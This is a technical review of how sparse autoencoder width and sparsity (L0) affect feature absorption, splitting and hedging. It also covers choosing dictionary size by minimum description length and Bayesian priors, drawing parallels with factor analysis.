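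Rotation may be a closer parallel. It usually favours solutions in which each variable loads on few factors, which can break up a general factor that affects every variable, even if the number of factors is correct. The sparsity penalty similarly favours solutions in which each input uses few latents.

In these small examples, neither width gives clean latents for a parent and child feature. An SAE with one latent mixes the two features, which is called hedging, and an SAE with two latents absorbs the parent feature into the child's latent. Reducing the width to avoid absorption makes hedging worse, and SAEs that nest narrow dictionaries inside wider ones face the same trade-off.

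### Why width depends on L0

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built activations from 50 correlated features, with an average of 11 present per input. They trained SAEs with 50 latents and varied L0. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every feature exactly. At 5, every latent mixed several features. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features.

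The reconstruction error did not show that an L0 of 5 was too low. The trained SAE, whose latents mixed features together, had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the 50 correct directions and the same L0 limit had an error of 4.88. With too few active latents, a correct dictionary has to leave some features out, while a mixed one can partly reconstruct them through correlations between features. A researcher who chose the SAE with the lowest error at that L0 would therefore reject the one with the correct features.

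A low L0 is also hard to correct later in training. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started at an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong, but starting at 20 and lowering it to 11 worked.

They then reduced the width to 25 latents for the same 50 features. The SAE should then represent the 25 most common features, and an average of 7.6 of these are present at once. The latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, though they still mixed in some of the rarer features because the SAE was too narrow. Halving the width therefore lowered the best L0 from 11 to about 7.6.

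This complicates any comparison between widths. The SAE with 25 latents is too dense at an L0 of 11, and the one with 50 is too sparse at 7.6, so using the same L0 for both puts one at a disadvantage. *Gemma Scope* includes a series of SAEs with about 16,000 to 524,000 latents and the same sparsity coefficients, but equal coefficients do not guarantee a suitable L0 at each width either. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, the effect of going from 16,000 to 65,000 latents varied with L0. A fair comparison would require first finding a good L0 for each width, which means training many more SAEs.

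In a real model, the number of features present is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using the absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, averaged over all pairs of latents. This average should be higher when latents mix the same features. In the artificial data, it was lowest at an L0 of 11 with 50 latents and at about 7.6 with 25. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the curves had an elbow near an L0 of 200, where probes that used only a few latents also worked best. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so by this measure they are too sparse.

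Like some scree plots, the curve can be hard to read. For one layer of Gemma, it had a long flat stretch, and its lowest point was not at the elbow. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the method is better at ruling out an L0 that is much too low than at finding the best one. They also suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

Other measurements give different values for the best L0. In *A is for Absorption*, the best single latent for each letter had the highest F1 at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma 2 2B, and 50 to 100 in the later ones. That test uses one latent per letter, while the probing test covers more than 100 tasks and lets a probe combine several latents. The hedging study found that L0 had only a minor effect, but its measure detects parts of features that get their own latent when 64 latents are added. It would largely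 miss the mixing that a low L0 causes, which is among features that already have latents.

### Training that finds neither the features nor the predicted mergers

Most explanations of merging and absorption describe the solution with the lowest loss, which training may not reach. Lionel Levine's research agenda MAIS proves that for one parent and one child, the best dictionary contains the parent and the combination of the two, which is absorption. It also proposes an experiment to test when SAEs trained on many such pairs recover the true features and when they merge them.

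Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, carried out part of this experiment on 64-dimensional activations with 256 known features, some of them paired as parent and child. The full plan is a grid of 165 combinations of the share of nested pairs, the sparsity penalty and the width (128, 256 or 512). Plascencia trained 20 SAEs for each of ten combinations, 200 in total.

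Recovery means that each of the 256 features has its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A merge is a latent that almost exactly equals a weighted sum of two features without being close to either. A split means that at least two latents match the same feature.

None of the 200 fits recovered all the features, and none contained a merge. In 44 fits, at least one feature had a matching latent, with 215 matches in total out of a possible 51,200. Five of the 20 fits with 512 latents contained splits.

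He then trained another 3,300 SAEs across the whole grid, using a faster and more common training method. Again he found no full recoveries and no merges, but there were occasional splits, all at a width of 512. A third of these SAEs had only 128 latents, too few to recover all 256 features, so full recovery was possible in only 2,200 of them.

Most of the 200 fits ended in what Plascencia calls a diffuse phase. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but a typical feature's closest latent had a similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. Random directions would give roughly 0.35, so the latents had moved towards the features during training but had not reached them. Doubling the length of training for one combination changed almost nothing. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 helped more, but only 3.6% of features had a match.

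The latents may still have mixed features even though none counted as merges. A latent that blends three or more features in similar amounts falls outside the definition, and a similarity of 0.6 is low enough to allow such blends. The definition would also miss the hedged latent from the two-feature example, which would count as a correct match because its similarity to f₁ is 0.957. The absorbed latent for "short" would count as a merge, since its similarity to each of its two features is 0.71.

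The conditions were also unusually hard. An average input contained between four and eight features, yet the SAEs used about 75 to 123 latents to reconstruct it. An SAE with more active latents than dimensions can rebuild the activations without finding the features. These SAEs therefore resemble an extreme case of an L0 that is too high. The largest penalty shrank the latents' activations without reducing the number of active latents. Plascencia used a basic SAE design, and newer designs that directly limit the number of active latents might do better. *SynthSAEBench* had more features per dimension, but its feature directions overlapped much less because it had 768 dimensions, and its SAEs recovered many features approximately.

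Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when a different kind of merger should occur. They consider a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as its children. Each child's direction is the shared fruit direction plus a part of its own of length α, and the cost of a solution is its squared error plus λ for each active latent. If k children are present, the SAE can use

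- one latent per child, with no error and a cost of λk
- one latent for fruit, with an error of α²k and a total cost of α²k + λ

The shared latent gives a loss no higher than separate latents if λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1). With α² = 0.25 and λ = 0.4, separate latents give the lower loss for two fruits (0.8 versus 0.9), but the shared latent gives the lower loss for four (1.4 versus 1.6). The best representation therefore depends on how many related features occur together, even when the features and the penalty stay the same.

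Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but here the parent replaces the children, whereas the latent for "short" replaced its parent. The result is closer to under-extraction, although its cause is the sparsity penalty rather than a shortage of latents.

The formula matched an exact comparison of losses to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings. This mostly checks the arithmetic, since the formula is derived from the same two losses. Trained SAEs provide a stronger test, and they switched within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the SAEs kept the parent alongside directions specific to the children, a mixed solution that the formula does not cover.

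The evidence from a real language model is less direct. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a prediction that, across 50 word families in Pythia-160M, the threshold for a family would have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with a measure of merging. They found +0.41. They traced this to the effect of family size on their measure and developed another based on the decoder directions. On families they had not used to develop it, the new measure gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers, and randomly grouped words did not reproduce the pattern. This supports some link between the formula and the structure of the dictionary, but the SAEs limited the number of active latents directly, so they were not trained to minimise the loss in the formula.

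A proof about the best dictionary shows which solutions the loss favours, and in small experiments trained SAEs often move towards those solutions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct features with an L0 slightly too low, training moved it to mixtures of features, as their proof predicts. But in Plascencia's crowded activations, the predicted merger never appeared. Training may still have found the best solution to its own problem there, because the theorem concerns two features and chooses the best code for each input, while an SAE has to compute its code with a simple encoder. A theorem about ideal dictionaries therefore cannot determine what a trained SAE contains.

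An SAE can also have as many latents as there are features and still fail to recover them. Many of Plascencia's SAEs had 256 latents for 256 features. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but hardly any of their latents matched a feature.

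## Whether splitting stops as the dictionary grows

If latents keep splitting however many a researcher adds, no width is large enough. Experiments alone cannot rule this out, because even the SAE with 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked latents for some concepts that the model could use. Theory can describe the best dictionary at any width, and small artificial examples can test whether trained SAEs approximate it.

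### One latent for every direction

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies dictionary learning, the problem that an SAE solves approximately. The task is to choose the latents' directions, their activations z and a constant vector b so as to minimise the average over all data points x of

‖Wz + b − x‖² + 2λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

Each column of W is a direction of length 1, and no activation can be negative. This version has no encoder, so every data point gets the best possible activations instead of those a simple formula would compute.

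Suppose that two latents at right angles reconstruct a data point with activations of 3 and 4. Their contributions add up to a vector of length 5. A single latent pointing along that vector could produce the same reconstruction with an activation of 5 instead of a total of 7, so the penalty would fall from 14λ to 10λ. Replacing two latents with one in this way always reduces the penalty if their directions differ, because the sum of two such vectors is shorter than their combined lengths. When latents are plentiful, the best dictionary therefore never uses two of them on one data point. The latent for "blue square" arose because it lowered the penalty in the same way, and here the same reasoning applies to every combination in the data, however rare.

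Data points can share a latent if they lie in the same direction from b, even at different distances. For a point at distance r with its own latent, the loss is (r − a)² + 2λa, where a is the activation. This is lowest when a = r − λ, so the best reconstruction falls short of the point by λ. If r is less than λ, the best activation is zero, because any positive activation would increase the penalty 2λa by more than it reduced the squared error.

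The same arithmetic shows when to stop adding latents. Suppose the current dictionary leaves a residual of length e on some data point. A new latent along that residual, with a small activation a, lowers the squared error by about 2ae and raises the penalty by 2λa, so adding it lowers the loss if e is greater than λ. Dorrell also proves the converse, that if no small change to the existing latents lowers the loss and no residual is longer than λ, the dictionary is optimal among dictionaries of any width.

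His proof relies on the problem becoming convex when there are enough latents, so no local optimum is worse than the best solution. For N data points, N(N + 1)/2 latents are enough. He builds on *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (Bach, Mairal and Ponce, 2008), which made dictionary learning convex by replacing the limit on dictionary size with a penalty.

The smallest optimal width is thus the number of rays from b needed to reach every data point farther than λ from b. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents were ever active, one for each arm. Splitting stopped because the data had only four directions. A larger λ can also lower the optimal width, because more points are then close enough to b to need no latent.

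Neither limit helps much with a language model. The activation for "Monday" varies with the sentence around it, so almost every data point has its own ray, and more text adds more rays. λ also excludes few points. For an SAE with 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small, λ is about 3% of an activation's distance from the mean, based on Dorrell's figures. This SAE left 14% of the variance unexplained, so a typical residual was about √0.14, or 37%, of that distance, which is twelve times λ. By the stopping condition, the SAE was far too narrow to be optimal. A dictionary that met the condition would be close to a list of the training examples, and we would learn very little from it about how the network works.

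### Why a parent and child feature cannot stay separate

Hierarchies split long before a dictionary reaches that limit. Dorrell derives a condition that any two latents in an optimal dictionary must satisfy. One latent's activations are first divided by their mean, and 1 is subtracted. On inputs where the other latent is inactive, the range of the resulting values must include the negative of the cosine similarity between the two latents' directions.

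If "dog" is the parent and "labrador" is the child, "labrador" is inactive whenever "dog" is inactive, so the only value in the range is −1. The condition therefore requires a cosine similarity of 1, which two different directions cannot have.

A small change to the dictionary shows why. Suppose the two directions are at right angles and both latents have an activation of 1 on labradors. Lowering the "dog" activation on labradors by 0.1 and adding 0.1 of the "dog" direction to the "labrador" latent's direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but reduces the sum of the activations from 2 to 0.9 + √1.01, or 1.905. Moving the whole "dog" direction, which is feature absorption, reduces the sum to 1.41. Because the first small step already lowers the loss, the separate solution is not even a local optimum.

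That step is possible only because every labrador is a dog. If "labrador" sometimes occurred without "dog", the same change would make the "dog" activation negative on those inputs.

The dictionary can become stable by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed, or by keeping a "dog" latent that does not activate on labradors. Dorrell regards the second case, absorption, as a kind of splitting in which one of the specific categories is "any other dog".

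He checked 14 million pairs of latents in the GPT-2 SAE and found no violations on text like its training data. When he ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia, strict hierarchies appeared. For example, a latent for foreign words in English text was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. The lack of hierarchies on the original text is therefore not evidence that GPT-2 lacks them, since the objective would remove them even if GPT-2 had them. A pair can pass this check with just one input on which the child occurs without the parent, so approximate hierarchies may survive.

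### Tiling a curve or finding a rarer feature

An SAE has a limited number of latents, so it also matters which features they represent. In the simplest case, each new latent represents the next most common feature, but a feature that varies continuously along a curve or surface can take up many latents.

Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points on a circle. Four latents, two for each axis, are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. More latents only reduce the penalty on total activation. A point halfway between two neighbouring latents needs a total activation of 1.41 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24. The loss kept falling until the SAE had dozens of latents.

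To see how this affects a whole dictionary, they treat training as a problem of allocation. The i-th most common feature again occurs with a probability proportional to i^−(1+α), and its loss falls as n^−β when it has n latents. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces. The best allocation of N latents then minimises the sum over all features of

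i^−(1+α) × nᵢ^−β

At the best allocation, adding one more latent lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it goes. Otherwise, moving a latent would lower the loss. This makes nᵢ proportional to i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, the most common features each take a fixed share of the dictionary, however large it gets. The last feature found is the one that receives about one latent, so the number found grows only as

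N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 0.73, so doubling the width yields about 1.66 times as many features. Increasing it 64-fold, from 16,000 latents to about a million, yields about 21 times as many. Roughly 30% of the latents represent the most common feature.

A single curved feature can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary in which only the most common feature was curved, with α at 0.5 and β far below it. An SAE with 100 million latents found only three million features, and about 97 million latents went to the curved one.

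Nobody knows α or β for a real network. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two *Gemma Scope* SAEs by how often they activate and found that frequency fell with rank, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. They suggest that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their model is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. Latent frequencies are also a poor guide to feature frequencies, because splitting changes how often latents activate. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, is that α lies between 0.07 and 0.34.

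The value of β depends on the shape of the feature. For points on the surface of a sphere with six to eight dimensions, it was about 0.05, which is below that range for α. For some of these spheres, the loss kept falling as latents were added, up to at least 10,000. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic because features vary in strength, and this result is their best argument that curved features may not be a problem.

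By Dorrell's reasoning, splitting should not stop early, because there are just as many directions to cover when the distance varies. The encoder probably explains the difference. A latent in an ordinary SAE activates when the input's component along its encoder direction exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it activates on points within 26° of that direction at a distance of 1, within 63° at a distance of 2, and on none at a distance of 0.5. A latent can therefore pick out a narrow arc only if the distance hardly varies. The early stop may be a limitation of the encoder, in which case a more flexible encoder could start splitting the same feature again.

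### Curves in a language model

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for curved features in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B and found smooth curves or surfaces for days of the week, years, temperatures and colours. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model seems to use the curve.

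They trained five kinds of SAE on one layer, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions. Adding more latents kept improving the reconstruction of each curve well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupied. If the SAEs had settled on two latents per dimension, as in the experiment with varying distances, a small group of latents would have reconstructed each curve. Different latents responded to different days of the week. When the curve represented calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

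These SAEs spread curved features over more latents than necessary, but this doesn't show that the number of latents per feature keeps growing with width. Bhalla and colleagues averaged the reconstruction results across SAEs, so we can't use those results to estimate β.

Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of runaway growth in *Gemma Scope*. If thousands of latents shared one circle, neighbouring latents would point in almost the same direction. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours were dead. Heavy splitting of a circle is therefore unlikely. The result is weaker evidence about surfaces with more dimensions, because an eight-dimensional space has room for tens of thousands of directions with no two that close.

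### A count that levels off

A growing number of latents is easier to interpret when the network's task is known. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* describes an experiment with networks of 64 hidden units, trained on three tasks. Each task has its own four bits, and the network must determine whether an odd or even number of them are 1. The SAEs had between 32 and 1,024 latents, and each was trained with one of four sparsity penalties.

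The paper counts "effective features" instead of latents. If pⱼ is latent j's share of all the activation in the SAE, the count is

F = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

A hundred latents with equal shares count as 100, but four latents with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as only 2.6. With penalty coefficients of 0.1 and above, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew, while with a coefficient of 0.01 it kept rising at every width tested. A coefficient of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

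Dorrell's stopping condition explains the levelling off better than a shortage of inputs does. A larger λ allows longer residuals, so new latents stop being worthwhile sooner. Inputs were not in short supply, because even the widest dictionary had fewer latents than the 12,288 possible inputs (three tasks times 4,096 settings of the twelve bits).

However, this also means the plateau depends partly on the penalty. The paper compares the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. It recommends using the count to compare networks under the same settings, not as the absolute number of features in any one of them. The count also gives little weight to rare latents, so it could stay almost flat while wider SAEs kept adding them.

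### Features that persist

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that wider SAEs should keep most of what narrower ones found. They assume that a network represents each input with at most K features from a finite list, and that the strengths of these features vary freely. Their version of dictionary learning allows up to K latents on each input and does not penalize the size of the activations.

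Under these conditions, no finite dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer than K active latents. A dictionary with fewer latents than there are features must use at least 2K active latents on some inputs. The coloured shapes example is consistent with this. The dictionary of nine latents needed only one active latent where the dictionary of six needed two, because each colour and shape was simply present or absent. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied separately, one "blue square" latent could not reproduce every mixture of the two.

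The same distinction explains why this result is compatible with Dorrell's. A finite dataset always lies on a finite number of rays, so one latent per ray can describe it. But freely varying features produce infinitely many rays, so no finite dictionary can have a latent for each.

Peng and colleagues also prove that wider dictionaries recover more of the most common features. The result applies to features that are common enough relative to the combined frequency of all features too rare to get a latent. A similar theorem covers families of one parent and two children, so a wide enough SAE should have latents for all three. In Dorrell's problem, the parent latent loses activation to its child because this lowers the penalty on activation. This shift has no such benefit when activation isn't penalized and enough latents can be active to represent both parent and child.

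They tested the theory on two models that convert a text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. At a width of 4,096, 73% of the latents for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every wider SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When they matched latents by their activations instead, the figures were 60% and 66%. Matching by activations is the stricter test of splitting, because an absorbed parent latent can keep its direction but stop activating on some of its inputs.

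One latent for strings that start with "a" seemed to split and then recover. In the SAE with 512 latents, it detected at least 88% of the examples in each of the groups "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best-matching latent still detected every "ah" example, but only 24% of "ab", 34% of "ap" and 39% of "as", and other latents had taken over those three groups. The widest SAEs again had a latent for the general prefix.

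But the number of active latents had also increased, from 32 in the narrowest SAEs to 128 in the widest. When Peng and colleagues also allowed 128 active latents in the narrower SAEs, the dip disappeared. The parent latent had split because the SAEs allowed too few active latents, not because they were too narrow.

This result can be reconciled with the parity experiment, where a weak penalty led to more splitting, if sparsity can be either too high or too low, as it was in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data. If too few latents can be active, one latent has to represent parent and child together, whereas the SAE can spread one feature over many latents if the penalty on activation is too weak.

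The persistence of common features doesn't show that the list of features ends. At least a quarter of the latents had no match in every wider SAE, and the wider SAEs were still adding rare ones. The theory also assumes that each feature has one fixed direction, so it doesn't cover the curves in Llama.

### Why factors run out

New latents are more likely to reflect the network when they represent something the dictionary could not express before. On the circle, the first four latents do this, and all later ones only reduce the penalty for representing the same points. Checking whether a new latent lowers the error or only the penalty can help distinguish the two cases. This check is less reliable for SAEs with a fixed number of active latents, because a latent for a common combination frees a place for another latent, which can then lower the error. A better test is to add the new latent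 to a narrower SAE, as in the stitching experiments.

A factor analyst does not face this problem in the same form. A factor for "blue square" would add nothing to a model that already had factors for "blue" and "square", because the correlations depend only on the space the factors span. The factor model also has no penalty on factor scores, so replacing two factors with one that points between them brings no benefit. Rotation favours simple loadings, but analysts usually rotate after choosing how many factors to keep, so it doesn't change the number.

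Adding factors must eventually account for all the correlations between tests. If four common factors produced the scores on 24 tests, those four reproduce all 276 population correlations, and a fifth explains nothing more. In a sample, a fifth factor can fit some of the remaining correlation due to chance and minor factors, but there are still only 276 correlations, whether 145 children take the tests or a million do. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary, however, has to reconstruct individual activation vectors, and every new text adds more of them.

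Counting eigenvalues has the same limit when researchers apply it to an SAE. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports an attempt to identify split features from the eigenvalues of a matrix that records which latents occur together. The attempt failed because the matrix cannot have more nonzero eigenvalues than the layer has neurons.

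## Choosing width by description length

A wider dictionary almost always reconstructs activations better, so a rule for choosing the width has to penalize extra latents. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, measures this penalty in bits. Under MDL, the best model is the one that gives the shortest message from which a receiver could rebuild the data, where the message describes the model and then whatever the model fails to explain.

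An event of probability P takes −log₂ P bits under an ideal code, so common events get short codes. The model's parameters cost bits too. An estimate from n observations is typically wrong by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so there is little point in sending it more precisely than that. Each parameter then costs about log₂ √n, or ½ log₂ n, bits. With q parameters and a likelihood of L, the message has a length of about

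−log₂ L + (q/2) log₂ n

This is BIC divided by a constant, 2 ln 2. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) explain in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* that the early form of MDL is equivalent to BIC in large samples, while later forms use more efficient codes.

### Dictionaries for images

Ramírez and Sapiro used MDL to choose the size of dictionaries for images. They cut each picture into patches of 8 × 8 pixels and rebuilt every patch from a few directions, which researchers in signal processing call atoms. Their message describes three things:

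- The atoms. Neighbouring pixels in an atom tend to be similar, so the code predicts each pixel from the ones above and to the left, and sends only the prediction errors.
- The atoms each patch uses, with their signs and strengths. Choosing k atoms out of p takes log₂ p bits to give k, and then the logarithm of the number of possible selections.
- The remaining error in each pixel.

A larger dictionary shortens the third part and lengthens the other two. The code also sets L0 separately for each patch, because the program stops adding atoms when the message stops getting shorter.

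They searched for the best size in two ways. The forward search starts with no atoms, adds one along the strongest pattern in the remaining errors, retrains the dictionary, and stops when another atom no longer shortens the message. The backward search starts with a large dictionary and removes the least-used atoms for as long as that helps. On "Boats", a standard test picture that takes 8 bits per pixel uncompressed, the results were:

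| Search | Atoms | Bits per pixel | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 |
| Forward, full retraining | 34 | 5.19 | 800 |
| Forward, brief retraining | 20 | 5.22 | 150 |

The message lengths differ by less than 2%, even though the largest dictionary has more than eight times as many atoms as the smallest. MDL still ranks them clearly, because 0.09 bits per pixel adds up to about 24,000 bits in a 512 × 512 image. The dictionary with 170 atoms is the best of the three. The forward search missed this solution because it stopped the first time that adding an atom did not shorten the message.

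The backward search also depends on its starting point. For "Boats" it started from a general dictionary of 250 atoms, and on a noisy copy of the picture it kept 248 of them. Researchers also have some choice in how many bits they use to encode an atom. Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, used log₂ n bits for every number in an atom. The 2011 code starts from half that and uses fewer bits for smooth atoms.

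*Learning Stable Multilevel Dictionaries for Sparse Representations* (2013) applied a minimum description length (MDL) score to dictionaries with up to 16 levels, trying 10 to 50 atoms at each level.

### Sparse autoencoders as codes

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for a network's activations. For each token, the sender says which latents are active and how strongly, and the receiver rebuilds the activation vector with the decoder. If the SAE has D latents and each strength takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about

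L0 × (B + log₂ D)

They apply this to SAEs for GPT-2 small with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on an average token. Each active latent takes 7 bits for its strength and 14.6 bits to identify it, so the code for an average token is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Doubling the width adds one bit per active latent, so the wider SAE gives a shorter code only if the average number of active latents falls to about 62 without any loss of accuracy.

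The condition about accuracy matters because the formula ignores reconstruction error. A researcher first has to decide how much error to tolerate, then train SAEs of various widths that meet this limit and round the strengths as coarsely as it allows. The researcher then calculates each SAE's code length from how often each latent takes each value, which gives a shorter and more accurate figure than the formula, and keeps the SAE with the shortest code. MDL does not determine how much error is acceptable, and a stricter limit can change the chosen width, as can the precision of the strengths. At 7 bits, doubling the width has to lower L0 by 4.4% to keep the code from getting longer, and at 3 bits by 5.4%.

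Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the procedure on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with SAEs that all had a squared error of about 0.0150. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 had long codes because they had to encode the strengths of many active latents, and their latents looked like small fragments of digits. In very wide SAEs, most of the code's length came from identifying which latents were active, and the latents looked like whole digits copied from the data. An SAE of intermediate width had the shortest code, and its latents looked like pen strokes that could belong to several digits.

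This result is encouraging, but it relies on how a sample of latents looked, and people already know that digits consist of strokes. The code began to lengthen at about the width where dead latents became more common, but Ayonrinde and colleagues did not test this link systematically. They also cite earlier experiments by Bricken and others on artificial data, in which a related measure of information changed direction at the correct number of features.

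### The cost of memorising the data

The formula is supposed to rule out an SAE that simply memorises activations. Such an SAE has one latent for every activation vector, so L0 is 1. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAEs saw texts of 128 tokens, so Ayonrinde and colleagues set D to 50,257¹²⁸ and reported a cost of 13,993 bits per token. Their own formula gives

7 + 128 × log₂ 50,257 ≈ 2,006

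They had multiplied the 1,999 bits for the name by the 7 bits for the strength instead of adding them. When a reader questioned the figure, they confirmed the multiplication and replied that 1,999 bits would still be more than 1,405, so the comparison holds.

The value of D is a bigger problem. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe a dictionary with one row for each activation in the dataset, but 50,257¹²⁸ is the number of all possible 128-token texts. Identifying one of the 300 million tokens in a dataset takes only about 28 bits. Memorising the dataset would then take 35 bits per token, far fewer than the ordinary SAE needs.

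Memorising takes many bits because of the dictionary, which the formula leaves out. Each latent's direction has 768 numbers, so sending one direction per token at 7 bits per number adds 5,376 bits per token. The directions of the ordinary SAE add only 0.45 bits per token when spread over 300 million tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues drop this term because the decoder's length does not depend on the amount of data. That is reasonable for a fixed width, but not for a dictionary that grows with the data.

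They also compare the SAE with sending the 768 activations directly, which again takes 5,376 bits. They acknowledge that this is slightly unfair because the SAE loses 7% of the variance, but it may be more unfair than that suggests. If the 768 numbers were independent, equally variable and normally distributed, an ideal code with the same 7% error would need ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.9 bits, for each number, and about 1,470 bits in total. That is only slightly more than the SAE's 1,405. Better codes could reduce both figures, so these numbers do not show that the SAE compresses much better than a direct code.

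### When splitting shortens the code

A sparsity penalty always favours a separate latent for a combination of features, whereas description length favours it only sometimes. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features, A and B, that are each either present or absent. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". If a latent is active with probability p, sending whether it is active takes an average of

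H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. Suppose that A and B each occur on 10% of inputs:

| Inputs with both features | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

L0 falls in both rows, but splitting shortens the code only in the second. It starts to do so when both features occur together on about 2.5% of inputs. A separate latent for a combination is therefore justified only if the features occur together noticeably more often than they would by chance.

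The rule works less well on the coloured shapes. If the three colours and three shapes are equally common and independent, the six separate latents take 6 × H(1/3), or 5.51 bits per input, and the nine combinations take 9 × H(1/9), or 4.53. The rule therefore selects latents for "blue square" and the other combinations, although the network represents only colours and shapes. Counting the decoder, at 5,376 bits per direction, would favour the six latents only up to about 16,000 inputs. Beyond that, the saving of about one bit per input outweighs the bits needed for the three extra directions.

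This happens because the code describes each latent separately. Even after recording that red is present, it uses bits to record that blue is absent. A code that used the relationships between latents would need the same number of bits for both dictionaries, because each can be worked out from the other. Ayonrinde and colleagues use separate codes because people should be able to understand one latent without knowing which others are active. But a short code of this kind describes the activations, and the network's computation may still divide into parts that differ from the latents.

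Feature absorption also depends on the code. Suppose that "animal" occurs on 40% of inputs and "dog" on 10%, always together with "animal". An ordinary code takes 1.44 bits per input if each has its own latent, but only 1.35 if the "animal" latent stays off for dogs, so minimizing description length favours absorption. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a tree-structured code, which records whether "dog" is present only when "animal" is. This takes 1.30 bits, with the "animal" latent still on for dogs.

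### Priors on the number of factors

Another way to penalize extra units is to assign a prior probability to their number and update it using the data. Knowles and Ghahramani (2010) did this for factor analysis in *Nonparametric Bayesian sparse factor models with application to gene expression modeling*. Their model allows infinitely many factors, of which only a finite number have nonzero loadings. They designed it for gene activity, where one regulator typically affects only a few genes, but *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (2011) explains the same idea with intelligence tests.

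The prior is known as the Indian buffet process. Each measured variable is a customer walking past an endless row of dishes, which are the factors. The first customer takes α dishes on average. The i-th customer takes each dish that m earlier customers have tried with probability m/i, and then α/i new ones on average. For p variables, the expected number of factors is

α × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/p)

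With α = 1, this is 3.8 for 24 tests and 6.1 for 240.

A program combines the prior with the data by going through the loadings one at a time and randomly setting each to zero or a nonzero value, with a higher probability for the option that better fits the data and the prior. It also tries adding new factors, and it removes a factor when no variable has a nonzero loading on it. After many rounds, the analyst has a probability for each number of factors instead of a single answer.

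In large samples, a nonzero loading has to improve the log-likelihood by roughly ½ ln N to be worth including, which is also BIC's penalty per parameter. Unlike BIC, this model penalizes only nonzero loadings, which addresses Asparouhov and Muthén's complaint about BIC's penalty.

The prior still influences the number of factors chosen. Under the standard Indian buffet process, the expected number keeps growing as variables are added. Ohn (2022) objects in *The convergent Indian buffet process* that a fixed number is sometimes more plausible, as with the main influences on stock returns. In Ohn's version, the expected number levels off at a value γ, which the analyst has to choose.

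Counting the factors afterwards can also give the wrong number. In simulations with six true factors, *Posterior Contraction Rates of the Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Processes* (2013) found too many, because the model added factors that only a few samples shared. The paper then counted only factors shared by at least five samples, so the result again depended on a cutoff. *Sparse Bayesian Factor Analysis when the Number of Factors is Unknown* (2018) warns that counting every column with a nonzero loading also tends to give too many, since a column with just one nonzero loading, for example, isn't a common factor.

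### Charging for every atom in use

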